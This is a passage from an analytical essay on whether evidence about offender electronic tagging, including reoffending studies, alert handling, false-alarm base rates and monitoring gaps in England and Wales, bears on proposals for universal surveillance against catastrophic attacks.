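| Proven reoffending within 12 months | 40% | 51% | 32% | 40% |
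| Reconviction for offences in the usual tagging period | 17% | 22% | 15% | 18% |
| Reconviction for offences during the whole order | 24% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Reconviction for offences in the year after the order | 39% | 38% | 30% | 33% |

The headline falls are 11 and 8 points. The gaps in the court data are smaller, but the two measures count different offences and cover different periods. When Brunton-Smith repeated the first analysis with the court data, the results were consistent. In the year after the order ended, the benefit had disappeared for community orders, but a gap of about 3 points remained for suspended sentences. This later comparison may slightly understate the benefit of tagging, because more people in the untagged group had already reoffended, and some of them may have been in prison and unable to offend again.

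Matching can only account for recorded differences. If magistrates gave curfews to people with settled homes, for example, and the records did not fully capture this, some of the 11-point fall would be due to their housing. Brunton-Smith accepts that the fall can't be attributed directly to the tag. The tagged group also had to stay in at night, and most of the comparison group did not, so the study tests a curfew and a tag together.

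The GPS evaluation by Sinclair and McAlonan comes closer to testing surveillance by itself. From 2021, people leaving prison in 19 police areas after sentences of a year or more for certain thefts, burglaries and robberies had to wear a GPS tag. Because tagging was automatic, officials had less scope to pick the people most likely to succeed. Among men, 26.2% committed a proven offence within a year, against 33.2% of a matched group, and the average number of new offences fell from 1.04 to 0.69. The tags had no detectable effect on how often people returned to prison for breaking their release conditions, on formal warnings, or on general compliance with probation.

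New Zealand uses more tags per head than almost any other country, and most are GPS tags. *Under surveillance* (Hawkes, Sellbom and Gilmour, 2024) compared men leaving prison there on GPS with similar men under other forms of monitoring. According to Sinclair and McAlonan's account of the study, the odds of both violent and non-violent reoffending over two years were about half as high in the GPS group. Administrative breaches did not fall. Some of the men wore the tag for only part of the two years, which makes it harder to say whether the effect came during or after monitoring.

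In Florida, by contrast, tagging seemed to have a smaller effect on violent offenders than on sex, drug and property offenders, according to a 2010 study by Bales and colleagues that Brunton-Smith cites. Two studies from different countries can't settle whether violent offenders respond less to tagging, but the question matters for any scheme aimed at killers.

Other tagging schemes have yet to show a benefit. *Electronic Monitoring of Domestic Abuse Perpetrators on Licence* (Foster and Youle, 2026) compared 225 tagged people with 225 matched untagged people. Police intelligence recorded at least one domestic violence incident for 44% of the tagged group and 40% of the untagged group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 5-percentage-point fall to a 13-point rise. Foster and Youle say it is too early to draw conclusions, partly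 because their measure leaves out emotional abuse and coercive control.

According to the National Audit Office, an interim evaluation of alcohol tags for prison leavers found no significant effect on recall to prison. But recall is an awkward measure of success, because tags might prevent some recalls by persuading people to stay sober and cause others by catching people drinking. These effects could cancel out.

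The auditors say curfew and GPS tags show promising results while people are wearing them. But they warn that the ministry still cannot tell which groups benefit most or whether the effects last, so it would have little basis for deciding who should get a tag if capacity ran short.

### Why tagging might work

Researchers have proposed many mechanisms, but the College of Policing notes that the studies in the reviews it covers contained too little information to test them statistically. The limited evidence available comes from the timing of the effects and from differences between groups.

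Fear of detection is the mechanism closest to the logic of surveillance. A burglar who knows that a GPS tag is recording his route may decide that the burglary isn't worth it, particularly if the police can check the record. The GPS result fits this explanation, but probation officers also received the data and may have used them to supervise people better. There is very little direct evidence about what wearers think. Foster and Youle got survey answers from 13 people. Ten called the tag a constant reminder of their conditions, and seven thought it would catch them if they did something wrong.

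A curfew tag can also work by disrupting routines. A man who has to be at home by seven can't get drunk in town or meet the friends he used to steal with. If this were the main mechanism, the benefit should appear during the curfew and fade afterwards, which is roughly what happened with community orders. People with tags had a smaller share of their new offences in the first three months, when most were still under curfew. In the court data, the biggest fall during the tagging period, 12 points, was among people whose original crime was robbery. But fear of detection would produce similar timing, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

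The third possibility is that tagging works by keeping people out of prison, where they can lose their jobs and mix with other criminals. The Swedish results suggest that jobs matter more. Access to tagging raised employment within three years by 13% and average earnings by 22%, mostly by making it easier to find work or change employers. Grenet and colleagues found much less support for the idea that prisoners learn crime from each other. If they did, tagging should have reduced crimes that take some skill, such as theft and drug dealing, but the significant fall was in more spontaneous crimes, such as assault and drunk driving. They also found no clear effect on divorce or separation.

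The effect of tagging may also depend on how people supervise the offender. In France, the benefit was larger for offenders who received home visits and for those who had to work. Henneguelle and colleagues suspect that tagging there became less effective as the programme grew and supervision became shorter and lighter.

### What would carry over to monitoring everyone?

Most of these mechanisms would not operate under universal surveillance. Avoiding prison helps only people who would otherwise go there. Disrupting routines requires a curfew or an exclusion zone, and Bostrom's freedom tag imposes neither. Home visits and help with finding work depend on staff who know the person, and no state could provide enough such staff for everybody.

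Fear of detection could still deter people wearing freedom tags, and might well deter them more strongly, because a freedom tag would record the burglary itself, while a GPS tag shows only that its wearer was nearby. Ordinary crime would probably fall. But the tagged men in the GPS study had recent convictions, a probation officer and a real prospect of going back to prison, and about a third of similar men without tags reoffended within a year. Most people commit no burglaries, so their offending rate could not fall by the same number of percentage points.

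The effect might also wear off, which matters for a freedom tag because people would wear it for life. For suspended sentences, Brunton-Smith reports that the fall in reoffending was concentrated in the first two months, although people typically wore the tag for about four, and suggests that tagging may start to lose its effect with time.

Bostrom's plan depends mainly on physically stopping an attack in progress, which these evaluations don't test. Even if tagging greatly reduced reoffending, that would be weak evidence that surveillance could stop people who aren't afraid of being caught, and a small reduction would not prove that it couldn't.

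Preventing catastrophic misuse also demands a much higher standard of success than reducing ordinary crime, because even one undeterred person could be too many. Sinclair and McAlonan estimate that GPS tags prevented about 1,200 proven offences over some 3,360 completed orders, if the results for men apply to everyone in the scheme. Tagging cut the number of reoffenders by about a fifth, which is a good result for a probation service even though about a quarter of the tagged men still reoffended within a year. If surveillance had the same proportional effect on the 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, more than 6,000 would remain. Even the best figure from these studies, the two-thirds reduction among young offenders in New South Wales, would leave about 2,600.

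## How many alarms are false, and what happens after an alarm?

To stop an attack in progress, officials have to believe the alarm, and someone has to get there in time. Electronic tagging in England and Wales falls short on both. It produces far more alerts than officials are known to act on, nobody knows how many are false, and evidence of a breach can take more than a day to reach the person who has to respond.

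### What becomes of an alert

The fullest figures come from a review that the Ministry of Justice commissioned and the National Audit Office summarises. The reviewers estimated that there were between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year. With 28,700 people tagged in March 2026, that is roughly 18 to 105 alerts for each year a person is tagged, or between one every three weeks and two a week.

Serco's staff have to review every alert, which works out at between 1,450 and 8,200 a day. They send officials a breach pack after 10% to 50% of alerts. Officials have recorded an outcome for only 20% to 27% of those packs, and nearly half of the recorded outcomes are "no further action". The table applies these percentages to 1,000 alerts.

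| What happens | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A software error causes the alert | 30 | 100 |
| Serco sends a breach pack | 100 | 500 |
| Officials record any outcome | 20 | 135 |
| The recorded outcome is "no further action" | about 10 | about 65 |
| The recorded outcome is something else, such as a warning or a return to prison | about 10 | about 70 |

The records show that officials took some action after between 1% and 7% of alerts. The true share could be much higher, because about three-quarters of the packs have no record of what anyone did.

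### Why nobody knows the false alarm rate

The only alerts we can confidently call false are those caused by software errors, which amount to between one every two years and ten a year for each tagged person. Serco's staff drop many other alerts without sending a pack, and the auditors don't say why. Some may be repeat signals from a single evening, or absences that somebody had approved but not entered in the system, so we can't conclude that more than 90% of alerts are false.

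"No further action" doesn't show that an alarm was false either. Suppose Mark was out on Monday evening because he had taken his mother to hospital. His probation officer might reasonably close the case, but the alert was accurate because Mark did break his curfew. Innocent explanations for a breach include hospital visits and merely stepping outside the perimeter of the property, according to a Sky News report carried by Black Country Radio.

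Officials may also drop a breach that had no good excuse. Police told the National Audit Office that the information they first received about breaches lacked the detail they needed to re-arrest someone, though this has improved. They also complained that when they bring someone on bail back to court, the court often reimposes the same conditions. If that is right, a busy officer has little reason to make the arrest. The auditors couldn't check how often courts do this because neither the ministry nor the courts service routinely analyses the outcomes.

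A punishment also doesn't prove that an alarm was true, since people in Wisconsin went to jail because of false alerts. The missing outcomes could skew the figures either way. Officers may record arrests more carefully than decisions to do nothing, in which case "no further action" is even more common than it looks. Or they may close trivial cases quickly and leave difficult ones open, in which case it is less common.

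At least 3% to 10% of alerts are false, then, and nobody has measured the rest.

### Why the estimates are so wide

The highest estimate of the number of alerts, 3 million, is nearly six times the lowest, 530,000, even though a computer generates every alert. The estimates may differ because people are counting different things. For example, a tag that loses its signal five times in an evening might count as one alert or as five. Half of 530,000 is 265,000, and a tenth of 3 million is 300,000, so both estimates may be consistent with Serco sending roughly 280,000 breach packs a year, about ten per person on a tag. The auditors don't suggest this, and the match could be a coincidence.

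If both of the lowest estimates were right, Serco would send only 53,000 packs a year. That seems unlikely. London's police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, told Sky News that his officers deal with "over 100 tag breaches a day", or more than 36,500 a year, which would be over two-thirds of the total for England and Wales. Yet police forces are mainly responsible for people on bail, who are only a third of those on tags. Rowley may be counting breaches differently from Serco, but the gap is large.

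Poor records are part of the problem. Serco ran old and new computer systems side by side until late 2025, and staff entered some data by hand. In February 2026, HM Prison and Probation Service was still unsure whether the data were being captured and processed correctly. The Ministry of Justice says in its statistics that data quality is still improving. The available data were too limited for the auditors to determine how many people break their conditions, what share of breaches gets a response, or how long the response takes.

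Operators of a universal system would find it even harder to measure their error rate, because investigators would have to establish what people had intended in a reasonable sample of cases, however good the computers were.

### From the alert to the response

Serco had 29 to 53 hours to send a breach pack, but between August 2024 and July 2025 it sent fewer than half of its breach notifications on time in most months, according to the National Audit Office. Officials had temporarily dropped some of its contractual targets, including the notification deadlines, while it changed systems.

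Serco has improved a lot since then. In April 2026 it sent 98% of its notifications and 97% of its breach information to outside officials on time, according to figures from the prison and probation service that the auditors did not check independently.

What happens after an alarm is much harder to measure. Under a process called Receive, Assess, Decide and Update, police forces take in the information, judge how serious it is, choose a response and tell Serco their decision. They have no agreed way to choose which cases come first, and the ministry can't simply impose one or set a target time, because police forces are operationally independent.

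Probation has fewer formal obstacles, but it was short of about 2,200 full-time staff in March 2026. The service told the auditors that its responses to breaches were often delayed or missed. Staff at one office said the packs took too long to arrive and were often lengthy and hard to interpret. A faster alert would not have helped much if the officer had no time to read the pack.

Serious breaches don't reliably get more attention than trivial ones. At one police force, the auditors saw cases where high-risk offenders had gone unmonitored for significant periods, and others with short gaps or technical faults. Staff often appeared to handle both kinds in much the same way, although the police have discretion to treat them differently.

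The Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates raise the same problems in their October 2026 inspection, which covers both the police response to bail breaches and probation's use of tagging. *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the inspectors made 30 recommendations, some to chief constables and the national police lead for tagging. A tag can't raise an alarm until it is fitted, and the inspectors, who looked at 180 cases, judged that only 55% of the GPS and curfew tags had been fitted promptly.

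EconoTimes also recounts a case from the *Guardian* in which a person raised the alarm. A woman called Michelle said that her former partner had punched her and later forced his way into her home and threatened her with a knife. After his release she reported him for two breaches, and after each report he went back to prison for 56 days. He came out again in October 2026, and she said he did not have the GPS tag that a police liaison officer had told her to expect. Michelle could tell officials why a breach mattered, which is information a location signal doesn't contain, but one case can't show that victims' reports work better than tags.

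Sky News points out that, because of these delays, people can commit crimes before the authorities hear about a breach. The prison and probation service told the National Audit Office that it reviews serious further offences for links to tagging failures and has not found an increase. That is mildly reassuring, but the service can't reliably tell how long people go unmonitored or whether they reoffend during that time, so it could be missing some cases.

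### Alarm fatigue and triage

People who receive a constant stream of alarms that need no action tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. This is dangerous because they then treat a real alarm like all the others, even though the equipment worked correctly.

The auditors describe conditions in which one would expect this, though they don't use the term. They report that low-value alerts "overwhelm the system" and that officials who depend on Serco's data have little confidence in it. An officer who has opened many packs about flat batteries may read the next pack less carefully.

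Some of what looks like alarm fatigue may be a shortage of staff, though. Hiring more officers will help if officers believe the alarms but have no time to respond, but if they have stopped believing them, the alarms need to become more accurate first. Nobody has the data on response times that would show which problem is bigger.

Triage, or sorting cases by urgency, can help with both. Suppose a police unit receives 40 breach packs a day and has time for 20. One pack concerns a man who is about to attack his former partner, but the officers can't tell which. If they choose at random, they have a 50% chance of picking his. If they first set aside six packs (15%) because they involve only short absences, and then choose 20 of the remaining 34 at random, the chance rises to 59%, provided his pack isn't one of the six.

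Triage might discard his pack by mistake. If there is a one in ten chance that his pack is among the six, the unit's overall chance of reaching him is 53%, which is still an improvement. The benefit disappears if that chance reaches 15%, the same as if the officers had discarded six packs at random. Triage can therefore make some mistakes and still help, as long as the cases it removes are less dangerous than average.

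London is piloting a version of this until the spring. Sky News reports that Metropolitan Police officers will not act when someone on court bail breaks a curfew or has a battery problem for less than an hour, unless that person is a particular risk to the public. Officers will still review every notification and give priority to high-risk people such as domestic abusers. The force expects breaches that require police action to fall by more than 15%.

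This forecast is fairly modest. Even if it is right, most of the work will remain, so trivial breaches are probably not the only reason the police are struggling. Now that the rule is public, a man who knows about it could go out for 50 minutes each evening and expect no response unless the police already consider him dangerous. That risk may be worth accepting to free officers for worse cases, but this depends on how often people do serious harm during short absences. The police have published no figures on this.

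### Other remedies, and what is known about them

Officials hope to reduce the number of alarms that reach the police or probation. According to the National Audit Office, a plan agreed in October 2025 includes removing unnecessary notifications, redesigning the breach reports and setting quality standards for the packs. The prison and probation service is also exploring whether the tagging service could take enforcement action on minor breaches itself, which would spare probation officers some work but give a private contractor more power over the people it monitors.

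The service intends to measure how satisfied officials are with the new process, which should show whether the packs have become easier to use. It won't show whether somebody has filtered out a case that mattered, because officials don't see the notifications that are filtered out.

A more ambitious idea is to alert the wearer. In a system called e-surveillance, Mark would get a message soon after he left his flat at 9 p.m., and might turn round and go home. For someone who has lost track of the time, this is quicker and kinder than a formal warning two days later, and it needs no officer. Bostrom's freedom officers would do something similar when they spoke to people through their tags. But a prompt works only if the wearer cooperates. It would not stop a determined attacker, who might learn from it that he had to hurry.

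Other projects try to get urgent information to the right person faster. EM Data Insights would give probation officers quick access to tagging data. A proximity system would link an offender's GPS tag to a device carried by his victim and raise an alert if he came within a set distance of her. Spain, Italy and Australia already use this technology. An alert means that the offender is near his victim, and the police know where to go, so the system comes closer than an ordinary curfew tag to what an interception system would need.

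It is too early to say whether any of these measures works in England and Wales. When the auditors reported in July 2026, the proximity pilot was in early development and the e-surveillance prototype had no rollout date. Officials had planned to pilot the probation tool from June and introduce it nationally in the autumn.

The number of alarms will probably grow. The ministry estimated in 2025 that up to 22,000 more people a year would need tags from 2027. It expects the police to deal with about 4,200 more bail breaches a year that end in custody, some of them unrelated to tagging. The police say they have received no extra money for this. Even if London's pilot achieves its 15% reduction, the extra cases could use up much of the time it saves.

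The hundred or so "specials" already get a faster response, and Serco scored 99.8% on its target for monitoring them in April 2026. But it would be much harder to give the same attention to 27,000 people, let alone everyone.

### Days or minutes

Tagging can be useful even when the response is slow. The prospect of arrest next week may deter a burglar, and a GPS trail can clear a suspect just as well a day later. The National Audit Office reports that police avoided an estimated 16,000 unnecessary arrests by using tag data to rule people out of thefts and similar crimes.

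Universal surveillance would have no such leeway if someone were about to release a pathogen. Under Bostrom's plan, AI would review alarms first and might need only seconds, whereas Serco takes 20 hours on average. The later delays would be harder to remove. In every country, someone with legal authority would still have to believe the alarm, and a police unit would have to be close enough to act on it.

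A device that stopped transmitting would be a particular problem. Under the prison and probation service's current definition, a person whose tag has lost its connection counts as unmonitored only after 14 days. A universal system could hardly allow that long, because an attacker would want his freedom tag to stop transmitting while he worked. AI would have no video to examine, so unless there were other sensors nearby, somebody would have to go and check.

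Responding to ordinary faults would take a lot of time. Suppose freedom tags had software errors only as often as the lowest estimate for ankle tags, about one false alert per person every two years. With eight billion wearers, that would be around 12 million false alerts a day, not counting any raised because the AI judged someone's behaviour suspicious. Engineers could probably build more reliable devices and resolve many of the faults remotely. But if just one in a thousand of those alerts needed a visit, officers would have to make 12,000 urgent visits a day because of faulty tags.

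## What happens to false alarms when the danger is extremely rare?

When a danger is extremely rare, nearly all alarms about it are false, even if the detector is very accurate. A detector that catches every one of a few thousand guilty people but also flags a tiny fraction of billions of innocent people will produce far more false alarms than true ones.

Mark's tag checks a known man against a written curfew, whereas universal surveillance would have to find unknown people by inferring their plans. Lie detector tests show how much harder that is. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) distinguishes tests about a specific event, where it is clear which facts would make an answer true, from employee screening, where examiners have to ask general questions. An honest employee who is asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised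 may not be sure of the answer.

### Bayes' rule

Three numbers determine how far an officer should trust a flag. The base rate, *b*, is the share of people who are plotters. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of plotters the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of innocent people it flags. Bayes' rule gives the chance, *p*, that a flagged person is a plotter:

*p* = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

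The top line counts the plotters who are flagged, and the bottom line counts everyone who is flagged.

Suppose that one person in a million is a plotter and that they all start preparing attacks in the same year. That makes 8,000 plotters in a world of 8 billion people, and Bostrom finds it plausible that the apocalyptic residual is larger. Suppose also that the detector catches all of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people a year. It then flags 8,000 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter, so *p* is only about 0.001 even though the detector classifies 99.9% of the population correctly.

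### A hundred innocent people for each plotter

Bostrom predicts that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Being jailed is much worse than being flagged. He also mentions that frightened states might lock up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of attempting such an attack. The two figures are consistent, since if a hundred innocent people are jailed for every plotter, each prisoner has about a 1% chance of being a plotter.

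To reach that ratio, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall tenfold, to 1 in 10,000 a year. If every flag led to prison, the state would still lock up 800,000 innocent people.

A detector that makes a fresh, independent judgment about everyone each day needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that judges people once a year. It can wrongly flag at most about 1 person in 3.7 million per day. But if the same innocent people set it off every day, a daily rate of 1 in 10,000 is enough, because it keeps flagging the same 800,000 people.

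The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, had warned that searching huge collections of records for terrorists every month, with a 0.1% error rate, could wrongly identify 3 million Americans a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) replied in *Information Awareness* that the errors would hardly be independent from month to month, so the total might be up to ten times too high. The true daily requirement for a freedom tag would also lie between the two extremes. Repeated errors would affect fewer people, but the same person, such as a biologist, might be wrongly suspected every day.

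Some people would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter. If each plotter would otherwise kill a million people, detention saves 10,000 lives for each innocent person imprisoned. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) calls the "better safe than sorry" argument fallacious, because avoiding missing one terrorist may mean harming an enormous number of innocent people. But it was discussing terrorism on the scale of the September 11 attacks. Someone worried about losing whole cities could accept its arithmetic and still favour detention. The case for detention also assumes that it would stop the attacks, which depends on how many plotters the detector misses.

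### How many plotters get through

A detector that catches 99% of the 8,000 plotters misses 80. To expect fewer than one miss, it has to catch more than 99.9875%. Even at that rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one plotter gets through, if the misses are independent. For a 90% chance of catching all 8,000, the detector would need a catch rate of about 99.9987%.

With the same data and method, officials could catch more plotters only by lowering the score at which the system flags someone, which would also flag more innocent people. Better data or a better method can reduce both misses and false alarms.

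It would also be very hard to verify that a detector was this good. As the National Research Council explains, investigators can estimate the false-positive rate by looking into a sample of flagged people, but a missed terrorist looks like everyone else until he attacks. The council knew of no data set that included both terrorists and other people and labelled them correctly. Testers could invent plotters and see whether the system found them. To be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1 in 8,000, they would need about 24,000 such tests with no misses. Even then, the tests would only show that the system could find the kinds of plotter the testers had imagined.

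### If plotters are rarer, or more common

The base rate of one in a million is a guess, and changing it changes the results a lot. The third column of the table assumes that the detector catches every plotter and flags 0.1% of innocent people a year.

| Base rate | Plotters among 8 billion people | Innocent people flagged per plotter | Yearly false-positive rate needed for 100 per plotter | Share of plotters to catch for fewer than one expected miss |
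|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9998% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.998% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | over 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | over 98.7% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | over 87.5% |

As plotters become rarer, false alarms become a bigger problem and misses a smaller one. If there are only eight plotters in the world, a fairly ordinary detector may flag them all, but officers have to find them among the 8 million innocent people it also flags.

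The relevant base rate is the share of people preparing an attack in a given year, which may be much lower than the share willing to carry one out. If only a tenth of the 8,000 started preparing in any one year, the detector would flag 10,000 innocent people for each active plotter.

### The argument over data mining

Americans debated a similar problem after September 11, when officials wanted to search travel, financial and other records for signs of terrorism. Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that the authorities should instead get better at finding and combining information about specific suspects.

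Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, told a Senate committee that such critics had misunderstood how the systems work. He accepts the base-rate arithmetic. In his example, a 99.9% accurate test of 300 million people, 3,000 of them terrorists, flags 2,997 terrorists and almost 300,000 innocent people. But he rejects the assumptions that one test determines the outcome and that everyone it flags is harmed as a result.

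The National Research Council sided with the critics on fully automated searches, concluding that they were neither a feasible nor a desirable way to identify terrorists, because unusual patterns usually have innocent explanations and false leads would exhaust investigators. Banks do better with fraud because they have plenty of confirmed cases to learn from and can clear up a mistake by contacting the customer. The council still thought software could help people decide where to look, as long as nobody was arrested or searched on its results alone.

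Taipale also wants officials to treat flags only as leads. He quotes Jonas as writing that data mining can help decide which suspects to pursue first, for example among hundreds of thousands of people with expired visas. The remaining disagreement is about searches that begin with no suspect, which is how a freedom tag would have to work.

Past results can't settle whether data mining prevents attacks. When senators asked for evidence that it had, Harper (2007) answered in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* that secrecy made it hard to tell which programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

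AI has improved enormously since then, and a freedom tag would supply much richer data than credit card records. Both should reduce errors. But developers would still have no confirmed cases of people preparing a black-ball attack from which an AI could learn.

### Checking in stages

In Bostrom's sketch, freedom officers and sometimes inspectors check the AI's flags. This could help because, by Bayes' rule, each check that confirms a flag multiplies the odds that the person is a plotter by *s*/*f*, provided its errors are independent of earlier ones.

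The odds start at one plotter to a million innocent people. The AI's flag multiplies them by 1,000, which leaves 1,000 innocent people per plotter. If officers recognise every plotter and clear 99% of the innocent people, 80,000 innocent people remain, or ten per plotter. If inspectors then clear 90% of those, one innocent person remains for each plotter, and false alarms are, on paper, no longer a serious problem.

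Each stage can also miss plotters. If each of the three catches 99% of the plotters who reach it, together they miss 238, compared with 80 for a single check. The expected total would fall below one only if each stage missed fewer than about 1 in 24,000.

Taipale answers that investigators can recover people missed earlier by following links from the terrorists they find. Jensen and colleagues tested a related idea in a simulation of 5,000 people in groups of five, with terrorists making up 2% of the groups. A first check gave everyone an imperfect score, and a second averaged each person's score with those of their contacts. The second check did better at every threshold because terrorists tended to have links to other terrorists. A version that looked up contacts only for the highest-scoring 2% and the people around them still did moderately well, with complete records on about 10% of people.

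Jensen and colleagues offer this as an illustration, without claiming that a real system would work. Terrorists are also 20,000 times as common in their simulation as plotters are in the example here. More importantly, they say the method would have almost no advantage against people who act alone. Taipale assumes that attacks large enough to endanger a nation still generally require some organisation, whereas Bostrom fears a technology that removes this requirement.

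The AI's errors and the officer's may not be independent either. The AI may flag a scientist who grows a dangerous bacterium to develop a vaccine, and the officer who watches the feed may be no better at telling what she intends. If a tenth of the 8 million innocent people flagged are like her and officers can't clear any of them, 872,000 remain after the second stage instead of 80,000. At 109 innocent people per plotter, the second check loses most of its value. Checking contacts could make matters worse, since the scientist's colleagues would have high scores for the same innocent reason.

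Taipale would also begin with a group in which terrorists are more common than in the general population. Suppose officials could identify a group that made up 9% of humanity but included 90% of the plotters. Watching only that group would cut the number of innocent people flagged per plotter from 1,000 to 100, but it would leave 800 plotters unwatched.

### When a flag costs only a question

The National Research Council argues that the threshold for a flag should depend on what happens to the person flagged. Officials need more certainty to keep someone off a plane than to look at a few more records. If a freedom officer only asked a question through the tag, 8 million false flags a year would mean about 22,000 unnecessary questions a day worldwide, or an average of one per person every thousand years. That seems a small burden for preventing a massacre.

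Some people would be questioned more than others, though. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, lists people whose conversations might set off a surveillance system, including novelists discussing scenarios, fans discussing film plots, and people who use alarming metaphors. The officers would probably question laboratory scientists more often than any of them.

Questioning someone is also a weak test, because a plotter with a degree in microbiology can give the same explanation as an honest colleague. The officer may then have to investigate further or let both go. Organisations that screen employees with polygraphs face a similar choice. According to the National Research Council, to find the few real threats they may have to stall the careers of many loyal staff or pay for expensive investigations.

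Officers may also be afraid to let people go. The ACLU notes that when someone the government flagged later turns out to be a real threat, everyone notices the earlier flag. An officer who expects to be blamed has a reason to send an inspector even when the person's answer sounds fine. Bostrom suggests barring people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need, which is milder than prison. Most people would hardly notice such a ban, but it could end a biologist's career.

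### Distinctive preparations

A detector can have a very low false-positive rate if innocent people almost never do what it looks for. In the "easy nukes" thought experiment, a bomb requires a particular arrangement of glass, metal and a battery. Once a government knew this, it could ban the arrangement. Cameras could then check for it, much as Mark's tag checks his curfew, and the system would no longer have to infer anyone's intentions.

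Much laboratory work is harder to police because the same steps can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. A government could ban the riskiest work outside licensed laboratories, and officers could enforce that ban without judging anyone's intentions. They would still have to judge the intentions of licensed scientists, but that is a much smaller group. Among a million licensed scientists, with the same base rate and the same detector, one would be a plotter and the detector would flag about 1,000 innocent people each year. The ratio of false alarms to plotters would be no better, but investigators could realistically look into 1,000 cases.

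To address the lack of past attacks to learn from, Taipale proposes looking for more common activities that precede attacks, such as identity theft, weapons purchases and the use of front businesses. The National Research Council agrees that searching for known patterns can uncover plots. This would work best against organised groups, because a lone attacker with a legitimate laboratory job might not need a false identity or a front business.

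When there is no distinctive act to look for, the system has to rely on signs of intention, such as what people read and whom they talk to. The council warns that suspecting people on these grounds is a step towards guilt by association and thought crime. In 2008 it also found no scientific support for inferring terrorist intent from behaviour or physiological signs.

### If surveillance deters people

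Surveillance might discourage some plotters before they start, which would make the false-alarm ratio look worse. If half of the 8,000 plotters gave up, the same detector would flag 2,000 innocent people for each plotter who remained. Officials should therefore not judge the system by this ratio alone.

Plotters who can't be deterred might still change their behaviour to avoid detection, and Taipale argues that this can give them away. When British forces set up roadblocks against the IRA, they often watched the side roads for drivers trying to avoid them. This works only if innocent people rarely do the same. An officer would certainly want to know why someone had covered the camera on a freedom tag, but if one innocent person in a thousand did so each year for privacy, officers would have another 8 million people to check.

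## Does tagging stop people who are determined to evade it or to kill?

Men wearing tags have carried out terrorist attacks in France and Britain. In two of the best-documented cases, the attacker was out during permitted hours or on an approved trip, so his location gave officials no reason to worry. Many other people go unmonitored without trying to, because nobody has managed to fit their tag or it has stopped working.

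### Required to wear a tag, but not monitored

In March 2026, about 8,900 people in England and Wales had an active monitoring order but no tag, or 24% of everyone who was supposed to have one, according to the National Audit Office. Officials were still checking how many were actually unmonitored, because staff had left some orders active by mistake. The Ministry of Justice says an order can also stay active after someone returns to prison if nobody tells the right authority.

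The prison and probation service ranks this as its most urgent performance problem. It has provisionally set 15% as a tolerable level and accepts that the true figure is probably higher. With 28,700 people recorded as tagged, it could meet that level only if at least 3,800 of the 8,900 cases were mistakes. The number of mistakes needed is actually higher, because the 28,700 included some people whose devices had been disconnected for 14 days or more.

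The service promised statistics on unmonitored people for late July 2026. Solicitor News reports that on 23 July the ministry published an annex on the monitoring status of people with orders, while it was still working on data quality and methods. Any count will depend on how many out-of-date records officials have found and on the 14-day rule for disconnected tags.

Failed fittings are the obvious possible cause, since none of the 8,900 had a tag on record. Serco receives about 220 new orders a day. In early 2026, it succeeded within two attempts 62% of the time. If that rate applied to every order, about 80 people a day would still have no tag after both visits. Serco still met its 95% target for fitting visits in February 2026, because the target counts attempts made on time, even if no tag is fitted.

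Some people wait much longer than a few days. In the joint inspection of October 2026, about one person in five had waited more than two weeks, according to EconoTimes. Nearly one case in ten still had no equipment assigned five months after monitoring should have begun. The inspectors blamed missed appointments, mistakes in setting up the monitoring, poor communication and fragmented systems. Serco says it tries to fit a device for everyone who needs one and tells the authorities when an attempt fails.

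A person can lack a working tag for several reasons, and most of them require no skill.

| Reason | Example | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | He won't let the officer fit the tag, or he removes it | Decide not to cooperate |
| Neglect | He misses the appointment or doesn't charge the tag | Nothing |
| Equipment failure | The tag stops working | Nothing |
| Administrative error | The order arrives late or gives the wrong address | Nothing |

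The prison and probation service can't reliably tell which of the 8,900 cases need action, so it would struggle to say how many belong in each row. The distinction matters because better address checks would help with administrative errors but would do nothing about a man who refuses to open the door. The records can also fail to distinguish refusal from neglect, since a man who pretends to have forgotten to charge his tag looks the same as one who really forgot.

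Fitting tags before people leave prison would avoid many of these problems, because officers would know where each person is. EconoTimes reports that a pilot of this approach was still running at six prisons during the inspection, although it had formally ended. This approach would not help with people on bail who never enter a prison.

### How often people tamper or abscond

Once people are wearing a tag, alerts seem to be uncommon, at least with alcohol tags. In June 2026, these tags registered neither a tamper alert nor an alcohol alert on 98.3% of the days people wore them, according to Solicitor News. At that rate, the average wearer would have about two days with an alert during a 120-day drinking ban. Some of the alerts will have been about drinking, and some tamper alerts will have been false, so deliberate interference must be rarer still. The figure doesn't include people who never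 had a tag fitted.

The best-known evidence on absconding comes from a study by Padgett, Bales and Blomberg (2006) of more than 75,000 people in Florida whom courts had confined to their homes, some with tags and some without. People on radio or GPS tags were much less likely to abscond, even after the researchers allowed for recorded differences between the groups. As with the studies of reoffending, they could not allow for everything a judge might have noticed. The study is still good evidence that most tagged offenders stay where the authorities can find them.

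The Florida result is about ordinary offenders with something to lose, and it may not hold for someone planning to kill. The coverage figures are also a bad sign for a system that has to include everyone. If a worldwide scheme missed 15% of people, the share British officials consider tolerable, 1.2 billion people would be unmonitored. Plotters would probably be more likely than others to avoid wearing a tag, but even if they weren't, 1,200 out of 8,000 would be unmonitored.

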